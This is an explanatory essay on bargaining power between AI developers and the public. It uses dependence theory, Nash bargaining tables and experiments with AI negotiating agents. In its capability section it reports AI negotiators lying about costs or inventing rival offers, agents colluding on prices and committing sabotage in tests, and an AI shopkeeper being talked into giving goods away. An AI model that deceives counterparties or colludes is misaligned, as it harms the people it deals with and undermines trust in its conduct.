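# Power asymmetry between AI developers and the public, and how a bargaining advantage could compound

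## The parties and what bargaining power is

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and set or negotiate the conditions on which almost everyone else uses them. Those conditions could get steadily worse for everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes a possible society in which ordinary participation requires dealing with AI systems that a few corporations keep behind APIs (interfaces through which customers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines), and in which those companies' advantages compound. If this is right, the public could lose most of its say over its own future through a long series of deals that each looked acceptable at the time, without a coup or an accident. How plausible this is depends on what bargaining power is and where it comes from.

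### Who deals with whom, and over what

An AI developer is a company that trains the strongest general AI models and decides who may use them, together with the few people who control it. In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their order changes from week to week and from test to test. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a composite score covering coding, science and office work, by one point over OpenAI's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by a point in the first week of November (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues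 (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 professional tasks. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, already counts fewer serious contenders and describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last.

For a customer, the quality of the next best choice matters more than who is first, so close rivals at the top help. Below them, the fallback is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. In Artificial Analysis's October index, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, against 58 for the leader. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had widened from 3 points to 12. It had just rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rests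 on private questions or held-back answers, so some of the increase may come from the new tests.

Control rests with a few people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which the company went public, a firm owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

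The public is everyone who deals with developers from outside, and their bargaining positions differ widely. A user accepts standard terms by ticking a box. A worker often has no direct dealings with the developer, because the employer signed the contract. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that workplace AI can make work safer and more productive, but can also bring surveillance, a faster pace and one-sided control. A firm buys access to models and, if it is large, negotiates the terms. A town may buy AI tools for its offices and may also decide whether a data centre can be built on its land. A government is a customer, regulator and tax collector at once, so it has several things it can offer or withhold.

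The parties bargain over terms, of which price is the most visible. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. The terms also cover who may use which model, what the developer may do with customers' data, who pays when an output causes harm, what taxes the developer owes, and what rules and permits apply to it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists restricted model access and the authority to modify terms of service among the things that concentrate decisions with the provider, and adds that explaining the model's workings to users does not fix this. A clause that lets one side change the contract later can matter more than the initial price.

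Written terms are not always followed. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of that revenue came from distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another one.

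### Power as the other side's dependence

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side loses more if there is no deal. The idea behind this definition comes from sociology. The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that his colleagues treated power as an attribute of a person or group and then went about ranking the powerful. The same person often dominates one partner and gives way to another, so "X has power" means little until someone adds over whom. Power, he concluded, is a property of the relation. He wrote it as a pair of equations:

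power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson left exactly how these two variables combine as an empirical question. A translation agency that runs all its work through one model, and finds that rival models handle its languages badly, depends heavily on the model's developer. A hobbyist who pays the same monthly fee for the same model but wouldn't much mind losing it hardly depends on the developer.

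Dependence in this sense is what a party would lose by ending a relationship. In *Interdependence and power* (1980), the political scientist David Baldwin distinguished this from a looser meaning, in which one thing merely responds to changes in another. He also drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who had observed that a country's gain from trade is exactly the part of its well-being that its trading partners can take away. Similarly, if an AI model improves and its rivals do not, its users gain from the improvement and stand to lose the same amount if they lose access, even if the developer has deceived no one.

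Each side depends on the other to some degree, so each has some power over the other. Emerson called the difference between their power the power advantage. When it is zero, neither side dominates, but each may still have a lot of power over the other. Baldwin retells Norman Angell's story about two men in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too.

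Events outside a relationship can also shift its balance of power. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates slowly comes to dominate the child with one, although neither child's character has changed. Similarly, a developer with limited computing capacity gains power over its existing customer when a second buyer appears.

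Emerson held that a lopsided relation is unstable, because it tempts the stronger side to use its power and so provokes a reaction. Balance returns if the weaker side comes to need less or the stronger side comes to need more. Each of these can happen through either variable, which makes four balancing operations:

1. The weaker party wants less of what the stronger one controls. A town council that had planned to let a model rank benefit claims leaves the ranking to its caseworkers.
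2. The weaker party finds other sources. The programming assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which run on other companies' models, offer their customers models from several developers, as 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, describes.
3. The weaker party makes the relation more valuable to the stronger one, usually by conferring status. A government might name a developer its official partner in a national science programme, and the developer would then have a standing it could lose.
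4. Weaker parties combine, so that the stronger one can no longer turn from one to the next. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes intermediaries that pool many people's information and negotiate over it with AI companies. A developer can ignore one writer who refuses to supply training data. It has a harder time ignoring a body that speaks for most of them.

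Emerson distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that complying is less painful. For example, a user who objected to a developer keeping her conversations may no longer mind after a year. She feels less discomfort, but the developer has as much power over her as before, and she is just as vulnerable to its next demand.

The theory predicts a tendency towards balance, but not how quickly it happens. Emerson wrote that the operation that occurs depends on the concrete case, and other routes may be blocked. His evidence was also modest. In two experiments, group members conformed more when they cared more about the group, and conformed less when other groups would accept them. These results support the two variables, but in small groups of people rather than software markets.

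### Outside options and the price

To quantify the same idea, economists define a party's outside option as what it would get if it refused the deal and did the next best thing. The teaching site Game Theory 101 explains that the better a party's outside option is, the more the other side must offer to keep it from leaving. The surplus is the total gain from the deal, which the parties divide.

The standard rule for the division comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) state it as follows: if x₁ and x₂ are what the two parties get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what each gets without it, they choose the division that makes the product (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) as large as possible. When the total is fixed, that product is largest where the two brackets are equal. Each side therefore receives its outside option plus half of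 what remains:

party's gain = its outside option + ½ × (surplus − both outside options)

Suppose an AI contract is worth 100 to a firm and costs the developer 20 to fulfil, so the surplus is 80. The firm could gain 40 from some other tool, while the developer has no other use for the capacity. Subtracting the firm's alternative gain from the surplus leaves 40, which the two sides split equally. The developer gains 20 above its cost, so the price is 40. The table shows what happens when only the alternatives change.

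| Situation | Firm's outside option | Developer's outside option | What remains of the 80 | Price | Firm's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has a decent alternative | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The alternative disappears | 0 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| The developer also finds another buyer | 0 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 55 |

The price rises from 40 to 75, even though the product, the cost of supplying it, the even split of the gains and each side's skill at haggling all stay the same. Once the firm loses its alternative, a breakdown in talks at the old price of 40 would cost the firm 60 and the developer only 20. The developer can therefore hold out for more, and the price rises to 60, where both would lose the same amount. When the developer then finds another buyer who would bring it a profit of 30, walking away at 60 would cost it only 10, so the price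 rises again, to 75.

The model accounts for haggling skill separately, in how the parties split the remainder. Miklánek's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, give risk aversion and unequal bargaining weights as reasons the split may be uneven. Economists often call that weight "bargaining power", a narrower meaning than the one defined above. If the developer in the first row took two-thirds of the remainder, it would charge about 47 instead of 40. Losing its alternative would raise the firm's price by much more. Miklánek also points out that outside options determine the terms of a deal even though they go unused when the parties reach one. The firm in the first row pays 20 less because it could buy the other tool, even though it never does.

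The formula needs a large correction. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected that economists often plugged outside options into Nash's rule naively. Their move-by-move analysis of bargaining predicts that an outside option has no effect unless the party would really leave to take it, and in their experiment that prediction did well against the conventional one. In the example, a firm with no alternative already gets 40 from the deal, so an alternative worth 40 gives it no reason to leave, and the price stays at 60. The developer's other buyer, worth 30, makes no difference either, so on this analysis all three rows of the table have the same price. An alternative worth 50 to the firm would lower the price to 50, because the developer would have to let the firm keep at least 50.

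Which version fits depends on what pushes the parties to settle, which Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) examined in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. If talks may collapse against both sides' wishes, leaving each with its outside option, the table is right. If the only pressure is impatience, the terms depend on how each side fares while the talks continue. A firm that keeps an open-weight model running during the negotiation is already using its alternative, so the table describes it well. A firm that would need a year to rebuild its software around a different model can only threaten to switch, and the threat helps only if the firm would carry it out. In both versions, a worse alternative either leaves a party's terms unchanged or worsens them.

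### Wealth, market share and legal authority

Bargaining power is different from wealth. Emerson deliberately left wealth out of his theory, since a possession that matters in one relation may not matter in another. Anthropic is an example. According to Fried, it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which summarises Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. Google alone was to receive $111.1 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, and nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces. A company can therefore have a large advantage over a small subscriber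 and still depend heavily on Google. Money does help a party that can use it to wait or to build an alternative, because it changes what that party loses without a deal.

Bargaining power depends on what buyers would do if the terms got worse, and market share only shows who buys today. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, Fried reports, but many of its customers pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year. If switching were easy, a developer could hold most of such a market and lose it quickly. It would have less power over its customers than a small seller whose customers cannot switch. Spending is also a poor measure of bargaining power, because Anthropic's models account for less than 0.1% of those large companies' expenses, and that fraction doesn't measure how much of their work would stop without the models.

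Market share and bargaining power do sometimes coincide. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in local government, reports that Microsoft has won over £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the second-largest supplier. More tellingly, staff in charge of digital services said in interviews that there were very few specialist suppliers, and several said that suppliers did not respond when they asked for features their sector needed. The interviews give only the customers' impressions, but a supplier's freedom to ignore its customer is close to what bargaining power means. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* similarly demands that contestability be practical; it is not enough for another product to be theoretically available.

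Legal authority is the third concept to distinguish from bargaining power. Emerson treated it as power that a group grants to a role and limits in the same act. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but the faculty would side with the lecturer against an order to polish the dean's car.

A state has authority over the companies on its territory but may still need what they make. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* recounts how, while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Weaker states are in a harder position. Segal warns that technology companies could cut them off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A state's authority affects a bargain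 by changing what each side can do if there is no deal. A law that made it easier for customers to move their data to a rival would improve their outside option, and a credible threat to close a national market would worsen the developer's.

### Restraint, and the very large customer

Suppose a developer could dictate terms and chooses not to. The firm in the example has lost its alternative, the price could be 60, and the developer goes on charging 40 because its managers think that fair. By the definition it has all the bargaining power of a developer that charges 60, since the definition concerns what a party is able to obtain. Emerson took the same view: he defined power as a potential, which shows itself only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather resist. The firm still gains 60 from the contract, but 20 of that now rests on the managers' goodwill and would go if they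 changed their minds or lost their jobs. (Whether power held in this way wrongs anybody is a separate, moral question.)

The price alone doesn't show whether a firm has a good alternative or a kind supplier, because it pays 40 in either case. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what would happen if the developer demanded more. The same question helps when a developer's restraint comes from rules. According to its registration statement, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Such a rule reduces a developer's bargaining power to the extent that someone outside the company can enforce it, and is closer to a statement of intent if the people who would benefit from removing it are able to do so.

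The other difficult case is a seller with one very large customer. Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or around $550 million each by 程's calculation. 程 reports that investors guess they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed this. Many of Anthropic's largest customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending at will. The customer seems to have more bargaining power in this case, and 程 suggests that the concentration of revenue may weaken Anthropic's position.

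A customer's size only partly determines its bargaining power. Losing a large customer hurts the seller if nobody else would buy the capacity, and it hurts more if the seller has fixed commitments. Suppose the developer in the example has already committed to pay the 20 for computing, whether or not the firm signs. Without a deal it now ends up 20 below zero, and the formula gives a price of 30 instead of 40. If other buyers are waiting for the same machines, the developer avoids that loss and the discount disappears. The customer may also depend on the seller. The maker of a programming assistant cannot easily drop Claude if its users insist on it, even if the assistant offers many other models. Both sides may then have a great deal of power without either having much of an advantage, as in the leaky boat.

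Anthropic's five largest customers made up about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, whereas the two largest had made up nearly that share the year before. Each of the largest customers therefore had less leverage over the company than before, unless its own alternatives had improved. Such leverage applies only to the customer's own dealings with the developer. The customer can win a lower price or a promise of priority access, but a single subscriber, whose departure the developer would not notice, still gets the standard terms.

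## Capability: bargaining with a stronger AI system

Companies have begun to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). The side with the better agent may get better terms even if neither side's alternatives have changed. The first section's formula splits the remaining surplus evenly, but a more skilful negotiator would get more than half. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments to measure how much more.

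### A market of Opus and Haiku

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the experiment closest to ordinary commerce. It was a week-long market for second-hand goods, held in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in the company's San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

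The company ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned of this only after they had completed a survey about the results. They then exchanged the actual goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

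Anthropic assigned the models at random, and many of the same items sold in several markets, so it could estimate how much a better model was worth. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical sale. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

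By these estimates, the two price effects almost cancel out when both sides have Opus, and the price is only 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. So Opus users got better prices because they had a better model than the other person.

Participants gave little sign of noticing any of this. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred Opus's results, and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that split could be due to chance, but there could also be a real preference for Opus that the sample was too small to confirm, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

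An agent's instructions mattered less than its model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less.

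The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made both models, the goods were cheap, and nobody had much reason to trick a colleague's agent. The price estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

Anthropic followed up with a more controlled market for books, described in *Project Swap* (2026). It reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. The market's main weakness was that the agents knew too little about their clients, and better haggling is of limited use when an agent pursues the wrong book. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

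### How large the advantage is

Other researchers have simulated negotiations, with no real clients and no goods changing hands, to run many more of them. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bought from and sold to one another. They negotiated over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, and each buyer had one of five budgets. Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models consistently outbargained smaller ones.

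The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, possibly because only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was selling, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, the choice of seller changed the discount by as much as 14.9 points. If the pattern holds in real markets, a customer gains less by upgrading its agent than a company loses by using a poor one.

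In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year, the choice of model also mattered more than the difficulty of the counterpart. The best and worst models differed by 0.215 on the test's measure of captured surplus, while moving from the easiest type of counterpart to the hardest changed the result by 0.051.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much it could sell. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it made an average profit of $931. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5-mini made an average of $680 as the seller, and the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 35.2% to 52.3%. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer before agreeing.

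A party that loses little by waiting can hold out more easily. Liang and Xu varied how much value each side lost with every round of delay, and told both agents the amounts. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer lost less by waiting and about 26% when the seller did. Changing which side lost less therefore moved the split by around 40 percentage points, while swapping the stronger and weaker model moved it by around 17.

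The paper also reports a more lopsided comparison, in which patience accounts for 90% of the variation in the split that the study's design explains and capability for 8%. Those percentages come from games in which each model played against itself, so they cannot show what a better model gains against a worse one. The comparison of 40 points with 17 is more informative.

This may explain why aggressive instructions achieved nothing in Project Deal. Telling an agent to be tough changes its tone but not what either side loses by waiting. Wording can matter, though. Imas and colleagues ran an experimental market in which people wrote the instructions for their own agents, and *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) notes that the results varied more than when humans negotiated directly.

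### A better model is not always a better negotiator

General capability predicts bargaining skill only imperfectly. When Liang and Xu paired the flagship models of three companies, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 mini bargained much worse than GPT-4.1, even though the two scored similarly on general tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and badly as a buyer.

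Even strong models made elementary mistakes. Ríos and colleagues found that the seller's first proposal largely predicted the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In principle, the price should depend on what the item is worth to each side, and an arbitrary opening figure should matter little. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) found that agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms. The final agreements again depended heavily on the opening offers.

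Some models also did not adjust to their own bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal et al., 2025) tested four small OpenAI models on negotiating the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Humans given the same task usually settled at the midpoint. The models tended towards one end of the range, and changing who had better alternatives and less time pressure often made no difference. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, reached a median price of $235,000 whether the buyer's position was strong or weak.

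Shah and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. They tested only small models from one company, and each model played against itself. Their instructions also described a strong or weak position in words but left both price limits the same, so the models may have treated only the limits as important. The finding does show that a negotiator can have leverage without using it. For example, a firm with an excellent alternative can still get a poor price if its agent never mentions that alternative.

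Ruthlessness does not reliably make up for a lack of skill either. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warmer agents achieved better outcomes, although many entrants had assumed that hard-nosed agents would win.

### AI against human negotiators

For now, many people who deal with a company's AI negotiator will negotiate for themselves. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus above the two sides' outside options, to the students' 39.7%. When they negotiated a job offer with several terms to trade off, the students, who had just been coached for that kind of negotiation, got 53.8%, which was not significantly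 more than half.

GPT-5 is no longer close to the best available model, so these results may understate what current systems can do. They also come from one school and from games with fixed payoffs. Still, most people have had less training than these students, and an ordinary customer would also be haggling over a price.

People can also beat an AI agent without being better at haggling. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). An agent that negotiates prices well may still be persuaded not to charge at all.

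Prejudice can also work against AI negotiators. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) asked 2,234 people to divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although every player was human. In mixed groups, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less per round, mostly because they received less from the deals they joined. Describing them as representatives of a human did not clearly reduce the gap.

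A person who sends an AI to bargain for her could therefore lose some of the benefit of its skill because the other side knows it is an AI. But this penalty depends on the opponent being a human who knows that, so it would not help a customer who is also using an agent or who believes she is dealing with a person.

### The limit that outside options set

Negotiating skill can only move the terms within limits. In the first section's example, the firm with a decent alternative will pay at most 60, and the developer will not accept less than its cost of 20. A perfect negotiator for the developer could raise the price from 40 to 60, but the firm would still gain 40, because otherwise it would buy the other tool.

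In general, a party gains at least its own outside option and at most the surplus minus the other side's outside option. The table shows these limits for the three situations from the first section.

| Situation | Lowest possible price | Price at an even split | Highest possible price | Most that skill can add for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has a decent alternative | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
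| The alternative disappears | 20 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| The developer also finds another buyer | 50 | 75 | 100 | 25 |

A better negotiator is worth twice as much to the developer when the firm has no alternative. Capability and dependence therefore reinforce each other: the customers who most need what a developer sells also have the most to lose to its superior negotiator. (The firm could gain just as much from skill of its own. With a perfect negotiator and no alternative, it would pay 20.)

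The experiments allow a rough comparison between the effect of a stronger agent and the effect of losing the alternative. If the developer's agent took 60.3% of the value left after subtracting both sides' outside options, as GPT-5 did against the business students, a firm with a decent alternative would see the price rise from 40 to about 44. That is a fifth of the increase caused by losing the alternative. If the firm also lost its alternative, the price would be about 68.

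Liang and Xu set both outside options to zero, so the whole surplus was open to bargaining. A firm with a good second supplier would have less at stake than the buyers and sellers in their simulations. Facing a stronger AI negotiator is therefore a serious disadvantage mainly for those who already have poor alternatives, unless the negotiator can get around the limit that good alternatives place on losses.

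### How a stronger system could get around the limit

The limit holds only if the firm refuses every deal that is worse than its alternative. Weak agents sometimes accept such deals by mistake. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the lowest tier of models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Zhu, Sun and colleagues saw buyer agents exceed their budgets and seller agents sell below cost. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* recounts one case in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

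Software that checks each contract against the client's limit before signing would catch most of these errors, and Liang and Xu recommend it for weaker models. This check cannot help when the limit is wrong. If the firm believes its other tool would bring a gain of 10 when the true figure is 40, it will pay up to 90 and could end up 30 worse off than if it had used the other tool.

A dishonest opponent can cause this kind of misjudgement deliberately, but the effect depends on what the lie is about. Suppose the developer invents another buyer who would bring it a profit of 30. If the firm believes this, the even split moves from 40 to 55, and the firm still gains 45, more than it would from its alternative. If the developer instead convinces the firm that the other tool is about to disappear, the firm may accept almost any terms. Only lies about the firm's own alternative, or about what the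 contract is worth to it, can leave it worse off than no deal.

AI negotiators sometimes lie. *PieArena* measured lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Other AI models judged what counted as a lie, and the researchers checked their verdicts against human ones. Models lied more when price was the only issue, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rising from 23% to 50%. Claims about costs, urgency and other offers are hard to check in that setting. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for humans.

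So far, lying seems to bring only a small advantage. In *PieArena*, a typical difference in lie rates between two models was associated with about two percentage points more of the surplus for the model that lied more. This is a correlation, and the games did not include future customers whom a liar could lose. A developer that relies on renewals has more reason to be honest, provided that customers can detect lies.

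A stronger system could also change the actual outside options without deceiving anyone, most simply by searching for better ones. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that leading models tend to fixate on the current bid when they could be looking into other buyers, and proposes a training method to correct this. A seller's agent that finds a real buyer worth 30 gets the same price of 55 as the agent that invented one, but the firm cannot undo the increase by checking the facts.

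The stronger side could also make the weaker side's alternatives worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes tests in which groups of Claude agents colluded and committed sabotage. Knudsen's *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (2026) reports that the agents colluded on prices. If the agents of two rival suppliers fix prices, a customer can no longer bargain by threatening to switch from one to the other. The firm in the example would move to the second row of the table even though the other tool is still on sale.

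These tests used agents in artificial settings, so they show that collusion can happen but not how common it would be. Capability can also improve the weaker side's options. A firm becomes harder to exploit if its agent can compare fifty suppliers or write a replacement for a program it used to rent. Whether stronger AI widens or narrows the range therefore depends on who can use it.

### Models on sale and models kept back

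Opus and Haiku were both on sale when Anthropic ran Project Deal, so a Haiku user who had known about the disadvantage could have paid for the better model. When anyone can buy either product, the gap is mostly a matter of money and awareness, and falling prices make money less of a barrier. Better software around a model also helps. *PieArena* found that adding modules to track the negotiation and plan tactics improved the weaker models a great deal and the best ones only slightly.

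*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two further remedies: giving everyone access to a basic agent, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. It leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds, such as rich people's ability to hire better lawyers. It also predicts that agents will reduce online platforms' power over their users.

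None of these remedies works the same way when the developer is the other party. A developer can bargain using an unreleased model that its customers cannot buy. Certification would not help, because no customer would have an agent of similar ability. The experiments do not measure this gap, because they compared models that were available to outsiders. The nearest figure is the 17-point difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and there is no good reason to assume that a larger capability gap would have a proportionally larger effect.

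Many of the public's dealings with developers involve no negotiation. A subscriber who accepts the standard terms would gain nothing from a highly skilled agent, because there is nobody to negotiate with. Negotiating skill matters in large business contracts, and when a town discusses a data centre or a government buys AI services. Even a perfect hidden negotiator could not charge the firm in the example more than 60 as long as the firm still had its alternative and knew what it was worth. A developer with a much stronger private model could gain more by using it to find new buyers or to outcompete the firm's other suppliers.

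The customer's own agent may also run on the developer's model. A firm that used Claude to negotiate its contract with Anthropic would be using a negotiator built by the other party. No experiment described here found a model favouring its maker. But Liang and Xu found that the split depends on whose model a party uses, and a customer who saw only its own contract would struggle to detect a small bias.

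## Information: what developers know and others do not

A firm that negotiates with an AI developer through an agent running on that developer's model may never learn whether the agent is bargaining as well as it can. The developer is better placed to find out, because it trained the model and can test it. Such a difference in knowledge can change the terms of a deal even when both sides bargain equally well and their alternatives to a deal stay the same.

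### What a town pays for not knowing

Suppose a town negotiates a two-year contract for an AI system that drafts replies to planning applications. The system will save the town $60,000 in the first year. It will then be upgraded, and will save $140,000 in the second year if the upgrade works or $60,000 if it doesn't. The contract is therefore worth either $200,000 or $120,000 to the town. For simplicity, assume that the developer has no costs, neither side has an alternative, and they split the gains evenly.

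The town thinks both outcomes are equally likely, so it values the contract at 160 and agrees to pay 80. That price would be a fair bet if the developer knew no more than the town, but the developer has already tested the upgrade. If the results are poor, it keeps quiet and accepts the 80. If they are good, it shows them to the town and asks for 100.

| Upgrade | Worth to the town | Price if both know | Price if neither knows | Price if only the developer knows |
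|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappoints | 120 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Works | 200 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Average | 160 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The town still overpays when the upgrade disappoints, but it no longer gets a bargain when the upgrade works, so on average it pays 10 more. The developer causes this without lying, only by choosing when to share what it knows.

A contract can remove this disadvantage. If the town agrees to pay half of what the system saves, it pays 60 when the savings are 120 and 100 when they are 200, provided that someone can measure them. A one-year contract also works if the town can still leave when the year ends.

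The town also has private information. It knows its own budget and how badly it needs the system, and a developer that overestimates either may ask too much and lose the sale.

### When silence costs the developer

The town should offer 60 rather than 80, because a developer with good results would have shown them, so silence suggests bad ones. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the best news disclose it, which makes the silent sellers look worse, so those with the next best news disclose too, until only those with the worst news have any reason to stay silent.

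Secrecy can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a rival's tool would gain the town 130. If the upgrade works, the developer's contract is worth 200, which is 70 more than the rival's tool, and the two sides can divide that difference. But a town that assumes the upgrade won't work values the contract at only 120, so it buys the rival's tool.

A developer's silence is harder to interpret when it could have a genuine commercial reason. Suppose half of all developers with good results hide them because the evidence would help competitors. If a developer discloses nothing, there is now a one-in-three chance that its results are good. The contract is then worth about 147 on average, and the price is about 73. A developer with bad results benefits from this secrecy, getting 13 more than it would from an informed town, while one that hides good results from its rivals gets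 27 less.

### How fast unreleased models are improving

Developers know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do, how they trained the models they already sell, and what customers do with those models. The most detailed evidence concerns unreleased models and comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

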